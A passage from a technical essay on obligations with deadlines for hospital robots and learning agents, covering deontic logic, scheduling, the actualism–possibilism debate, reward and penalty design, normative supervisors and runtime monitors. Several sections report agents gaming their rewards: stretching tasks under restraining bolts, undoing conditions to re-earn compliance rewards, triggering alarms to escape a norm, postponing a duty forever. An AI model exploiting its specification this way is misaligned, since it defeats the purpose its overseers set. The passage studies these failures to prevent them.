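| 21 | 0% | 0% | too late for certainty |

As in the last step of the dominance ought, the robot ought to do whatever all its safe actions have in common. At minute 9 it may leave or wait. At minute 10 leaving is the only safe action, so the duty to deliver by minute 30 becomes a duty to leave immediately.

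Whether the robot still has the obligation at minute 11 depends on the logic. In one of Broersen's variants, an agent has an obligation only if it can ensure that it meets it. The robot's obligation then disappears at minute 11, even though it would still succeed nine times in ten, and the model need not record a violation at minute 30. A robot could therefore escape any delivery obligation by waiting eleven minutes. In Broersen's basic version, no strategy guarantees that the obligation ends before ρ or δ occurs. The basic version is therefore better for recording violations, and the ability condition is better used only for planning. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) distinguishes ten readings of "ought implies can", so a specification that relies on the principle should include the reading it uses.

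The designer should also specify that if the robot has not left by minute 10, it leaves as soon as it can. "Maximise the chance of success" is not enough, because leaving at minute 11 and leaving at minute 20 both succeed nine times in ten. But if the trip is slow, leaving at minute 11 makes the robot one minute late, while leaving at minute 20 makes it ten minutes late.

Nothing is certain outside a model, so the hospital may prefer to require a success rate such as 95 per cent. The latest start is still minute 10, because the chance of success drops straight from 100 to 90 per cent after that. A required rate of 90 per cent would allow the robot to wait until minute 20. The hospital also has to specify whether the rate applies to each delivery or to the average across deliveries. A robot that leaves at minute 10 on half its trips and at minute 20 on the other half succeeds 95 per cent of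 the time overall, but half the patients have only a 90 per cent chance of getting their medicine on time.

Better information can let the robot start later and still be safe. If a camera shows by minute 10 whether the trip will be slow, the robot can leave at minute 10 on slow days and at minute 20 on other days without ever being late. But the strategy must depend only on what the robot can observe. Suppose either the corridor or the lift is out of order and the robot does not know which. In Broersen's logic, it has a strategy that ensures delivery, which is to take whichever one works. Like the rescuers who do not know where the miners are, the robot does not know enough to follow that strategy.

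### Several deadlines competing for the same time

Now suppose the robot has two 12-minute tasks, both due at minute 30. Each task alone can wait until minute 18, but together they take 24 minutes, so the robot has to begin the first by minute 6. If it checks the obligations separately at minute 10 and has started neither task, it finds that it can still meet either one, although it is already certain to violate one of them. The program therefore has to test whether a single strategy meets all the obligations.

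When the deadlines differ, the order of the tasks matters too. Suppose tasks A and B each take 12 minutes, with A due at minute 20 and B at minute 30. To find the latest start, the program works backward from the task with the last deadline. B must begin by minute 18, so A must end by then, two minutes before its own deadline, and begin by minute 6.

| Order, starting at minute 6 | Task A, due at 20 | Task B, due at 30 | Result |
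|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | ends at 18 | ends at 30 | both on time |
| B, then A | ends at 30 | ends at 18 | A is ten minutes late |

Engineers who build real-time computer systems call the first order *earliest deadline first*. If a single robot has all its tasks available from the start, and some order meets every deadline, this one does too. If a successful schedule puts a task with a later deadline directly before one with an earlier deadline, swapping them makes neither late. The task with the earlier deadline now ends sooner. The other ends when the pair used to end, which is by the earlier deadline and so also by the later one. Repeating such swaps puts all the tasks in order of their deadlines, with none late.

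The rule determines the order of tasks but not when to start them, and it can fail when its conditions do not hold. Suppose the robot begins a 12-minute task at minute 0 and cannot interrupt it. At minute 1 a 5-minute task arrives that is due at minute 8, but the robot cannot begin it until minute 12. If the robot had waited one minute, it could have met both deadlines. The rule also works badly when there is too much to do. A robot with a 20-minute task due at minute 19 and a 10-minute task due at minute 25 will finish both late if it follows the rule. It should postpone the 20-minute task, which it cannot finish on time anyway, and do the 10-minute task first.

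Uncertain travel times make competing deadlines even tighter. Suppose the robot takes one medicine to ward 6 and then another to ward 2, both due at minute 30. Each leg takes 10 minutes with probability 0.9 and 20 minutes otherwise, independently of the other.

| Total travel time | Chance |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 81% |
| 30 minutes | 18% |
| 40 minutes | 1% |

No starting time makes success certain. The robot succeeds 99 per cent of the time if it leaves at minute 0, but only 81 per cent if it leaves at any time from minute 1 to minute 10. If the required success rate is 95 per cent, it has to leave at minute 0.

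### Whether waiting until the last moment is a fault

A robot that always leaves at minute 10 meets the 30-minute norm in this model, and it may have good reasons to wait. A nurse may cancel the request at minute 5, or another request from the same ward at minute 8 may save the robot a trip.

Waiting until the last possible moment leaves no margin for error. If one trip in a hundred really takes 25 minutes, a robot that leaves at minute 10 is late on those trips, while one that leaves at minute 5 is not. Unexpected work can also make a robot late. Suppose a robot with a 12-minute task due at minute 30 is still waiting at minute 17, when two more 12-minute tasks arrive, both due at minute 47. Even if it starts immediately, it finishes the last one at minute 53, six minutes late. If it had done the first task straight away, it would have finished everything by minute 41.

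If the hospital considers such waiting a fault, it has to specify that, because the deadline alone does not make it one. The table compares four norms for the simple delivery, where the latest safe start is minute 10.

| Norm | Leaves at minute 10, arrives at 20 | Leaves at minute 15, arrives at 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver within 30 minutes | complies | complies |
| Also keep delivery within 30 minutes certain until it happens | complies | violation at minute 11 |
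| Also leave at least 5 minutes before the latest safe start | violation | violation |
| Also leave within 2 minutes, unless a more urgent task is waiting | violation | violation |

The second norm is a maintenance obligation to stay in safe states. Under this norm, the robot that left at minute 15 took a forbidden risk, even though it was lucky. The third adds a margin, which the hospital can base on how often its estimates of travel times are wrong. The last is the easiest to check, but it makes the robot leave even when waiting would be sensible. The hospital could instead shorten the deadline to 25 minutes, which moves the latest safe start to minute 5. But it would then have to count a delivery at minute 27 as a violation, even if the delay makes no difference to the patient.

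### Professor Procrastinate

These calculations assume that an agent that can still act at the last safe moment will do so. Philosophers have studied what follows when it will not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the standard example to Holly Smith, who published it in 1978. In a well-known version by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter from 1986, Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has time for it. But if he accepts, he will keep putting the review off and never write it, although nothing prevents him from writing it. Horty gives the four possible outcomes these values, as Pigozzi and van der Torre report:

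| | Writes the review | Does not write it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 10 | 0 |
| Declines | 4 | 5 |

If he declines, a less competent reviewer takes over, and if he then writes a review anyway, he wastes his time.

According to *actualism*, an agent ought to make the choice that would actually lead to the best outcome. Accepting would lead to an outcome worth 0 and declining to one worth 5, so Procrastinate ought to decline. According to *possibilism*, an agent ought to make the choice that belongs to the best course of action he could follow over his life. Procrastinate could accept and write the review, which is worth 10, so he ought to accept. The two views agree about what he is able to do, and they agree that he ought to write the review once he has accepted.

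Reinforcement learning has a similar distinction. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes *on-policy* learning, in which the agent values a step by the action its policy selects next, and *off-policy* learning, in which it can use the best available action instead. If Procrastinate's policy were to write one review in five, on-policy learning would value accepting at 2, less than the 5 for declining. Off-policy learning would value accepting at 10.

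The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst outcome. If Procrastinate accepts, as he ought to on this view, nobody gets a review. The objection is stronger when more is at stake, for example if a patient gets no medicine because a robot accepted a delivery it will not make. Possibilists answer that Procrastinate also has a *conditional* obligation to decline, given that he will not write.

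Actualism, however, seems to excuse people because of their own faults. Professor Procrastinate escapes a duty only because he is disposed to neglect it. In an extreme case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could easily kill nobody on either day. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today.

In Jackson and Pargetter's version of actualism, if "accept and write" counts as a single option, Procrastinate ought to take it because it is the best one. But he also ought to decline, and he cannot do both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their reply that he can still do everything he ought. If he did accept and write, it would be false that he would fail to write after accepting, so he would never have had a duty to decline.

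This reply keeps the theory consistent, but the theory still rejects an inference that planners need. As Nair (2021) explains in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, an actualist can hold that an agent ought to accept and follow through, yet deny that the agent ought to accept. The derivation of the robot's duty to leave at minute 10 depends on the rejected inference, because it goes from the duty to complete the delivery to a duty to take the first step. The derivation therefore assumes possibilism, and it is reliable only for a robot that will take the remaining steps.

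### Horty's oughts over strategies

Horty's dominance ought for a single moment favors neither accepting nor declining in Procrastinate. Accepting can lead to an outcome worth 10 or 0, and declining to one worth 5 or 4, so neither choice dominates the other. Nair notes an odd result in a similar case, where someone will misbehave at a wedding if they accept the invitation. On this ought, it is not even true that they ought to avoid accepting and then misbehaving, because accepting is an optimal choice and does not rule out misbehaving.

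For this reason Horty extends the theory to series of choices. *Strategic Oughts* (2001), a chapter of his book, treats a strategy as a function from moments to actions available at those moments. An agent ought to see to it that p if every optimal strategy guarantees p. Procrastinate's best strategy is to accept now and write when the book arrives. It guarantees 10, and no other strategy can yield more than 5, so he ought to accept.

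The result depends on the *field*, the part of the tree of possible futures over which the agent plans. The theory agrees with possibilism if the field includes the later choice about writing, but again gives no advice if the field includes only the present choice. Pigozzi and van der Torre point out that the narrower field makes accepting look like a gamble on Procrastinate's later choice, whereas the example assumes that he will not write. Narrowing the field does not produce the actualist verdict that he ought to decline.

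Horty suggests that the actualist may really mean that Procrastinate ought to decline *given* that he will not write. Nair replies that a possibilist would accept this too. The dispute is about what he ought to do without that condition, and Nair sees no obvious way for Horty's theory to accommodate the actualist's answer.

### Positions between the two

*Securitism* bases what an agent ought to do on what the agent can secure by a decision now. It takes future failures as given only when no such decision would prevent them. If Procrastinate would write the review after firmly deciding today to accept and write it, he ought to make that decision, even if he is about to accept with no intention of writing. But if nothing he could decide today would get the review written, he ought to decline. Portmore defends a version that also requires the intentions and attitudes involved to be ones the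 agent could reasonably have. Critics reply that securitism still excuses people whose faults are too strong for them to overcome today.

Other philosophers keep both verdicts and rank them. Michael McKinsey proposed *levels of obligation* in 1979. Procrastinate's primary obligation is to accept and write. If he will not do that, he has a secondary obligation to decline. Accepting and not writing therefore violates both obligations, while declining violates only the first. This resembles a norm with a fallback duty, except that the fallback applies before the agent has failed.

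The hybrid views in *Moral Obligations* use two kinds of moral "ought". Timmerman (2019), in *Effective altruism's underspecification problem*, prefers a hybrid that is possibilist about which actions are right and actualist about how to decide. On this view, Procrastinate acts wrongly by declining, because he could have accepted and written the review. But when deciding what to do, he should take his weakness into account and decline.

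All this assumes there is a fact about what Procrastinate would do. *Probabilism* develops an alternative for people who think that freedom requires an open future. A designer usually has only frequencies, and can use them to apply the expected-value ought to the agent's own later choices. The calculation is the same as for the $5 bet, so Procrastinate should accept if he writes more than half of the reviews he accepts, and decline if he writes fewer than half.

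### Accepting a task for an unreliable agent

In a hospital, a program often accepts a job that a separate robot carries out. Suppose a scheduler can accept a delivery for an old robot that will not complete it, and the scheduler cannot make the robot do so. Using Horty's values, the outcome is worth 10 if the job is accepted and the old robot delivers, 0 if the job is accepted and the robot does not deliver, and 5 if the scheduler declines and a slower service takes over.

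| View | What the old robot ought to do | What the scheduler ought to do |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | accept and deliver | decline |
| Actualism | decline | decline |
| Securitism | accept and deliver if a decision now would secure it, otherwise decline | decline |
| Levels of obligation | accept and deliver, or failing that, decline | decline |
| Hybrid with an actualist decision procedure | accepting and delivering is right, but it should decide to decline | decline |
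| Horty's ought over strategies | accept and deliver | no obligation either way |

Under possibilism, the scheduler ought to decline, because it cannot make the delivery itself and the best it can achieve is 5. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, gives a similar answer to the objection that a friend should advise Procrastinate to decline. He says advisers ought to do the best *they* can, which sometimes means giving false advice. For example, if a child who ought to turn right always does the opposite of what we say, we should not tell the child to turn right. Horty's ought does not settle whether the scheduler should accept or decline, because accepting could still lead to 10 if the old robot delivered, and dominance does not take into account the knowledge that it won't.

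Nearly all the views therefore agree about the scheduler but disagree about the old robot, which affects what the hospital should record. On the actualist view, a robot that always declines because it would fail has a clean record, so its manufacturer has little reason to repair it. The possibilist and the defender of levels would both record that the robot did less than it could. The hospital can follow actualism when it assigns jobs and possibilism when it assesses the robot.

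The scheduler may also be able to make the old robot more reliable. Suppose the robot completes 30 per cent of its jobs, so that accepting is worth 3 on average. If sending reminders raises the completion rate to 80 per cent but reduces the value by 1, accepting and sending reminders is worth 7, which is better than declining. The scheduler could also take over the decision to leave, so that the old robot cannot put it off.

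The latest safe start needs the same correction. If the robot leaves as soon as it is told, the scheduler can safely wait until minute 10 to send the instruction. If the old robot sets off up to 4 minutes after each instruction, the scheduler has to send it by minute 6.

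## Building the norm into an agent that plans or learns

An agent that knows the latest safe start will leave on time only if it also prefers the duty to whatever else it could be doing. Most planning and learning programs determine such preferences by adding up numbers.

These programs usually work on a *Markov decision process*, a model with states, actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each step. Probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything in the past that matters. The agent looks for the policy with the highest average total reward. To keep the total finite when the process never ends, designers usually multiply a reward that comes t steps later by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and as about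 3.5 ten steps later. An agent that knows the model can compute the best policy in advance. In reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't know the model, so it estimates by trial and error how much each action is worth in each state.

### A duty that never pays enough

Take the broken wheelchair again. Let the trip to the workshop last one step and earn a reward of 1, once. On every other step the robot delivers medicines and earns r. If the robot goes now, the first two steps are worth 1 + γr. If it goes at the next step, they are worth r + γ. Everything afterwards is the same, so going now is better by

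1 + γr − r − γ = (1 − γ)(1 − r)

If r is less than 1, the robot should go now. If r is 2, it should wait, and because it faces the same choice at every step, it will wait forever. Never going is the best plan here, whereas never sending the traffic report was the worst, so a perfect learner will learn never to go.

Discounting does not help. Fallenstein and Soares use it to give an agent a reason not to wait, which works if the agent has only one goal. In this example, discounting also shrinks the rewards for deliveries, and no value of γ below 1 changes which option is better, only by how much. With γ = 0.99 and r = 0.5, going now is better by only 0.005, and a learner whose estimates are off by more than that may still wait.

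Now add a deadline. If the robot has not made the trip within the first n steps, it receives a penalty P at the next one. With r above 1 the robot still gains from every delay, so if it goes at all, it goes on the last permitted step. The trip then costs it r − 1, and the penalty one step later counts as γP. The robot therefore goes if

P > (r − 1)/γ

With r = 3 and γ = 0.9, a penalty of 2.3 is enough, however distant the deadline is. Longer trips need much larger penalties, because the robot gives up its other rewards from the start of the trip, while the penalty comes only after the end. For a trip of k steps that earns its reward of 1 on the last step, the condition is

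P > r(1 − γ^k)/((1 − γ)γ^k) − 1/γ

| Length of the trip | Reward given up, without discounting | Penalty needed, γ = 0.99 | Penalty needed, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 steps | 29 | 30.7 | 54.9 |
| 30 steps | 89 | 104.6 | 676.6 |

The penalty also determines how much risk the robot takes. Suppose a one-step trip succeeds nine times in ten, earns its reward only if it succeeds, and can be repeated. With r = 3 and γ = 0.9, a robot facing a penalty below 2.6 never tries. Between 2.6 and 5.5, it tries once, on the last step, and misses the deadline 10 per cent of the time. Above 5.5, it starts at least one step earlier and misses the deadline at most 1 per cent of the time. A penalty of 3 is enough to make the robot try, but a designer who wants a 95 per cent success rate needs one above 5.5.

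### Weighing goals against norms in a plan

In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, Zohreh Shams and colleagues build the penalties into a planner. Each norm has five parts: its type (obligation or prohibition), the action that triggers it, the action it concerns, a number of time units, and a penalty. The planner generates every sequence of actions that achieves at least one goal. It scores each plan by adding the values of the goals achieved and subtracting a penalty for each violated obligation instance, then picks the plan with the highest score.

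Their example is an agent that plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a survivors' camp 18. One norm forbids building a shelter within 3 time units of detecting shocks, with a penalty of 5. The planner finds three plans:

| Hospital | Camp | Violations | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | none | 25 |
| yes | yes | two instances of the ban on building | 25 + 18 − 10 = 33 |
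| yes | yes | none | 43 |

The agent picks the third plan. If that plan were unavailable, it would pick the second and break the norm twice. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 would reduce the second plan's value to 23 and make the agent give up the camp.

The example's other norm shows how easily a duty can change when it is translated into a program. The wording requires the agent to stop distributing water *for* 2 time units after detecting poison, which is a maintenance obligation, but the formal version requires it to stop *within* 2 time units, which is an achievement obligation. Detecting poison is one of the agent's own actions, so a plan in which nobody tests the water never triggers the duty. The hospital goal has a similar weakness, because it counts as achieved if medics, water and medicines are all present at a single moment, even if the water stops right afterwards.

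A planner also needs a rule for deadlines that fall after the plan ends. Shams and colleagues assume there are none, but mention the alternatives of counting all such obligations as met or all as violated. If they count as met, the planner can avoid a penalty by choosing a plan that ends before the deadline. The method also assumes actions always have their intended effects. The design allows for replanning when something goes wrong, but the program does not yet include this.

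### Rewards for meeting a requirement

When actions can fail, the agent needs a policy instead of a fixed plan. *Optimal by Design* (Elrakaiby, Spoletini and Nuseibeh, 2020) presents a language for writing requirements and a method that turns them into a Markov decision process. In its example, one requirement for a robot waiter is to be at table 1 within 4 time units after customers there ask to order. The method adds a small automaton to the state, which is inactive until the customers ask and then counts down from 4. The robot earns a reward of 100 if it reaches the table before the countdown ends.

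Since a computer solves the process in advance, the robot only has to look up its next action, which takes about 200 nanoseconds. In simulations of 100,000 steps, the robot met more requirements per step than a controller that followed one plan at a time and replanned when that plan failed, partly because the policy accounts for likely events. For example, if a second table will probably order soon, the robot can wait and take both orders to the kitchen together.

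However, this robot loses only the reward it would have earned if it misses a deadline. If other work earns a larger reward, it will ignore the table just as the hospital robot ignores the wheelchair. Rewards for compliance can also give an agent a reason to create duties. In an example by Elrakaiby and colleagues, the agent earns 100 for making a condition x true whenever x is false. One action makes x true with a probability of 0.8 and costs 10, and another makes it false again and costs 5. An agent that keeps switching x off and on earns 100 per round at an average cost of about 17.50. A hospital robot that earns a reward for every delivery to a ward without painkillers could likewise gain by taking the painkillers away again.

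*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) applied rewards for temporal formulas to learning agents. The title refers to a *Star Wars* device that makes droids obey. An authority attaches formulas about finite trajectories to a learner, which receives an extra reward when it satisfies them. The authority and the learner can describe the world in different terms. For example, the learner may perceive only its position, while the formulas mention requests and approvals.

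Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that restraining bolts, which reward an agent for satisfying a norm, work badly for conditional norms. An agent satisfies "if you are at a tree, do not cut wood" at every step at which it is not cutting wood. The bolt therefore rewards the agent at almost every step, and the agent can collect more reward by making the task last longer.

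They demonstrate the problem with a merchant who collects wood and ore and sells them at a market. Collecting an item earns 50 and unloading it at the market earns 100. The bolt gives a reward of r for every step without a violation, and γ is 0.9. Cutting wood earns 50 at once and 100 at the market six steps later, which is worth 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶ = 103.1 in total, so r has to be above 103.1 to stop the merchant from cutting wood. But the merchant can also stay in an area with bandits and keep making hopeless attempts to escape. That takes 15 steps instead of 10, which brings five extra rewards of r. Staying is the better choice unless r is below 60.0, so no value of r prevents both behaviours.

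### Penalties for violating a norm

Neufeld and colleagues therefore reversed the bolt, so that it charges the agent for violations and pays nothing for compliance. The approach resembles Anderson's definition of obligation through violation. If the merchant has to reach the market before sundown after leaving home, the formula for a violation is

F (at-home ∧ (¬at-market U sundown))

A program translates the formula into an automaton, adds the automaton's memory to the merchant's state, and subtracts the penalty when the automaton detects a violation. A merchant who arrives at the step when the sun sets is late under this formula but on time under O(ρ ≤ δ). To make that arrival on time under this formula too, the designer has to replace "sundown" with "sundown and not at the market".

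After a violation, the program resets the automaton. For an achievement obligation, the automaton returns to its initial state, so the merchant is penalized once for each missed deadline. After missing the sundown deadline, the merchant therefore has no further reason under the norm to go to the market. If the duty should persist, as it does for a late painkiller, the designer needs another norm with its own penalty. For a maintenance obligation, the automaton returns to its state just before the violation, so the agent is penalized again for every further step out of compliance.

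With a penalty of 50, the merchant learned after 5,000 practice runs to take a shorter, less profitable route and reached the market before sundown. In another test, it had to stay out of dangerous areas (penalty 5) and hand over its goods if bandits attacked (penalty 120). It could not avoid the first dangerous area, where it handed over its goods, but it went around the second. Without the reset, the first violation would have removed any reason to avoid the second area. The results are encouraging, but they come from one small map, and the researchers found the penalties by trial and error.

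A year later, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan showed how to compute the penalties in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*. In multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), an agent keeps a separate score for each objective, here one for each norm. The designer ranks the norms. The program then finds the policies that could be best under some set of penalties, picks the one that violates the highest norm least, breaking ties by the next norm, and so on, and calculates the smallest penalties that make this policy the best.

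In the main test, the norm of reaching the market before sundown ranked above the norm of avoiding dangerous areas. The program set the penalties at 15.5 for missing the sundown deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The more important norm has the smaller penalty, presumably because the merchant also earns money at the market and needs little extra incentive to get there on time. The merchant crossed one dangerous area that it could not avoid and went around another, although the route through that second area offered more goods. When it had only the norm about dangerous areas, it circled near home until time ran out.

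The best policy is guaranteed to minimise the *discounted* number of violations, in order of priority. With γ = 0.9, a violation seven steps from now counts as 0.48, so the agent prefers two violations in seven steps' time to one now. A hospital would probably prefer the single violation. The computation took about two and a half hours even on this small map, and in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the number of states.

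Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, replaced the learner's table of estimates with neural networks, which can handle far more states. They tested the agents in the video game Pac-Man, in a maze with two ghosts and 55 food pellets. Calculating the penalties exactly is not feasible at this scale, so their program tries different penalties and compares the resulting policies. They also dropped the strict ranking of norms. If every move carries some risk of violating the highest norm, an agent with a strict ranking only tries to reduce that risk, ignoring its task and all its other norms. Under their looser ranking, a large improvement on a lower norm can justify doing slightly worse on a higher one, and they report better performance overall.

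A strict ranking that puts avoiding collisions above punctuality would keep a delivery robot in its dock, where the dominance ought also allowed it to stay.

### A separate supervisor

A designer can also keep the norms outside the learner. In 2022, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues described a *normative supervisor*, a program that uses a theorem prover to check which of the agent's possible actions comply with its norms. They wanted it to handle changing values and situations where no action complies.

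Most tests of the supervisor also use Pac-Man, in which a player earns points by eating ghosts. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilt the supervisor with a different reasoning program. Its "vegan" Pac-Man may not eat any ghost, and its "vegetarian" one may not eat the blue ghost. The learner practised for 250 games, and the supervisor was then tested over 1,000 games. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), the supervisor also took part in training, in a smaller maze with one ghost. The norm there was to be benevolent, and further rules specified that eating a person is not benevolent and defined what counts as eating the ghost. An advantage of the supervisor is that a designer can write such definitions down and other people can read them.

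*Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld 2024) improved how agents learn with the supervisor. But according to the 2024 work on restraining bolts, this approach takes a lot of computation and does not handle norms about time. A supervisor that checks one step at a time would let the robot postpone the wheelchair task forever, unless the designer adds a countdown to the state and forbids waiting once the latest safe start time arrives.

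Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, develops a supervisor with several advisers, each representing a stakeholder such as the user or the manufacturer. The advisers give arguments for and against applying a norm in the current situation, and a judge uses these arguments to decide whether the agent has violated it. The example norms forbid speeding and stopping on the road. The judge scores one transition at a time, so a deadline again requires a countdown in the state. Alcaraz tested the system in several versions of a simulated taxi task and recorded the reward and the number of violations during training.

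The thesis also studies *norm avoidance*, in which an agent exploits the conditions under which a norm does not apply. If a robot may enter the operating area during a fire alarm, for instance, it could learn to set off the alarm. But an agent can also make a norm inapplicable for good reasons. The experiments on norm avoidance therefore vary three things:

- whether the agent or something else makes the norm inapplicable;
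- whether the agent could reach its goal without violating any norm;
- whether the agent has a second goal that it can reach only by making the norm inapplicable.

A robot is avoiding the norm if it sets off the alarm to save two minutes, but it is doing its job if it sets off the alarm because it has found a fire, even if its next delivery is quicker as a result. Counting violations would not distinguish these cases, because the count is zero in both.

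### Norms as constraints on the policy

An agent that is only penalised for violating a norm can still violate it if the reward is high enough. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) instead has the agent maximise its reward only among the policies that satisfy the norm. A typical norm in the paper's language is "with a probability of at least 85 per cent, reach the goal without entering a hazard first".

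They describe the problem as having two levels. Their logic builds on the expected-value ought, so an agent's obligations are whatever is true when it maximises some value. Meeting the obligation therefore means maximising one value, which may remain unstated, and carrying out the mission means maximising another among the policies that are left. The designer writes only the formula for the norm and the reward for the mission. The procedure is:

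1. Find a policy that satisfies the norm.
2. In one state, calculate for each action the probability of satisfying the norm if the agent takes that action now and follows the current policy afterwards. Discard the actions for which it is too low.
3. Switch to the remaining action with the highest value, if it improves on the current one.
4. Repeat this for all states until nothing changes.

The result may be only a *local* optimum, a policy that no change in a single state can improve, although changes in several states at once might. Makarova and Abbas tested the procedure on two models small enough that they could find the best policy by checking every one.

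| States in the model | Norm | Highest possible value | Did the procedure reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | reach a certain state, at least 40% | 71.05 | yes |
| 4 | reach one state without passing another, at least 56% | 69.98 | yes |
| 6 | reach a certain state, at least 30% | 78.71 | no |
| 6 | reach the goal without entering a hazard, at least 85% | 168.42 | no |

Adding random choices helped the procedure escape local optima. For the norm in the last row, the procedure with its best setting found the optimal policy in 42 of 100 runs, a modest result for a model with six states.

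The check in step 2 can also fail for duties without deadlines. Suppose the norm is that the wheelchair must certainly reach the workshop at some time, and the current policy is to take it there now. Waiting for one step passes the check, because the robot would then follow the current policy and go at the next step. If the robot gets more reward on the ward than at the workshop, the procedure changes the policy to waiting. At the next step the robot is in the same state, where its policy is now to wait, so it never goes. As in the procrastination paradox, each decision to wait relies on a later trip that the same decision cancels. The published proof assumes that a change that passes the check keeps the whole policy acceptable, which is false in this case.

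Makarova and Abbas check the final policy in their experiments, and a designer should recalculate the probability after every change. Adding a countdown to the state removes the loop, because each step then leads to a different state, and waiting on the last permitted step fails the check. Makarova and Abbas's language can express time limits, but none of the norms they tested has one.

In other cases the check is too strict, because it demands the norm's required probability in every state from which success is still possible, although the norm concerns only the start. If the norm requires a 90 per cent chance of success, a robot that starts with that chance may have bad luck and reach a state where its best chance is 50 per cent. No action in that state passes the check, so the designer has to specify what the robot does next.

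### What an agent can learn from limited experience

An agent that learns by trial and error needs enough experience to tell good policies from bad ones. An objective is *PAC-learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if some learning method very probably finds a nearly optimal policy within a number of trials that can be calculated in advance. That number may depend on the size of the environment and the accuracy required, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.

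Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that a formula of linear temporal logic is PAC-learnable if and only if it has a finite horizon, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. "Deliver within 30 steps" has a finite horizon, while "eventually deliver" and "never enter the operating area" do not. Their experiments with existing learning methods support the result.

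An example shows why no method can get around this. A robot has to reach the ward eventually and can wait at either of two lifts. One is out of order and never comes. The other has a one-in-a-million chance of coming each minute, so a robot that waits there forever is certain to reach the ward. But if the robot can practise for only 10,000 minutes, there is a 99 per cent chance that it sees no lift and can only guess which one to choose. More practice does not solve the problem, because the working lift could come even less often.

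With a deadline of 30 minutes, it hardly matters if the robot chooses the wrong lift, because even the working lift has at most a 0.003 per cent chance of coming in time.

Some safety properties cannot be learned with guarantees, so the line between learnable and unlearnable norms differs from the line between safety and liveness. For example, "Never enter the operating area" is a safety property, but a robot cannot learn with guarantees how to comply with it. If the robot parks where passers-by push it into the area once in a million minutes, it will almost certainly violate the norm one day, but 10,000 minutes of practice will probably not reveal the danger.

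*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) later showed that a broader class of objectives is learnable. Roughly, an objective is *computably continuous* if, for any desired accuracy, one can calculate a number of steps after which the rest of the trajectory makes no noticeable difference. Discounted rewards with known bounds meet this condition. With γ = 0.9, everything after the first 44 steps has less than 1 per cent of the total weight. A discounted penalty for entering the operating area is therefore learnable, but what happens an hour later has very little effect on the choices of a robot that minimises it.

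The agent can also assume that anything that can happen has some minimum probability. If a working lift has at least a 1 per cent chance of coming each minute, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that it comes within 459 minutes. A robot that has waited that long can reasonably try the other lift. This assumption is risky for safety norms, which often concern events much rarer than a 1 per cent chance per minute.

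For many norms, the hospital can choose a horizon. It can replace "never enter the operating area" with a requirement that the robot keep the probability of entering during each eight-hour shift below a stated limit. Each shift then creates a new obligation instance with a finite horizon. As with the faulty battery, though, small risks add up. With a 0.1 per cent chance per shift and three shifts a day, the robot has about a 67 per cent chance of entering the area at least once in a year.

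## Monitoring whether the obligation was met

A robot that keeps its risk of entering the operating area at 0.1 per cent per shift will still probably enter it at some point in a year, and the hospital will want to know when. A *monitor* is a program that reads the events of a running agent and reports whether each obligation is met, violated or still pending. It needs only those events, not an account of how the agent chooses its actions.

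For the delivery norm, the monitor keeps a list:

1. When a ward sends a request, the monitor adds an entry with the order number and the deadline, marked "pending".
2. If the ward receives that order while the entry is pending, the monitor changes the entry to "met".
3. If the deadline passes first, the monitor changes it to "violated".

The clock has to trigger the third step, because an idle robot produces no events. "Met" and "violated" are final, and only "pending" can change.

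| Obligation | "Met" at the earliest | "Violated" at the earliest |
|---|---|---|
| (a) deliver within 30 minutes | when the medicine arrives | at the deadline |
| (b) keep the box below 8 °C until delivery | on delivery | when the box reaches 8 °C |
| (c) stay out of the operating area | when the robot goes out of service | at the first entry |
| take the wheelchair to the workshop at some time | when it arrives there | never |

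On the corridor journey, the monitor reports (a) and (b) as met at 14:24. On the journey with the busy lift, it reports a violation of (a) at 14:30 and of (b) at 14:32. Norm (c) is still pending on both journeys, although the robot has never been near the operating area.

The wheelchair obligation stays pending as long as the wheelchair is on the ward, because no finite trajectory can violate it. On the monitor's list, a year-old entry looks the same as one from this morning. The hospital could have the monitor display each entry's age and raise an alarm after 30 days, but that would amount to setting a deadline.

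### Two kinds of pending

The verdict "pending" covers both a robot that has done nothing wrong so far and a robot that has not yet done its job. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) uses four verdicts to separate these cases. It treats every run as finite but of unknown length, so the monitor can also determine what the result would be if the run ended now.

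| Verdict | If the run ended now | Can later events change that? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| permanently satisfied | satisfied | no | (a), once the medicine has arrived on time |
| currently satisfied | satisfied | yes | (c), before any entry |
| currently violated | violated | yes | the wheelchair is still on the ward |
| permanently violated | violated | no | (c), after an entry |

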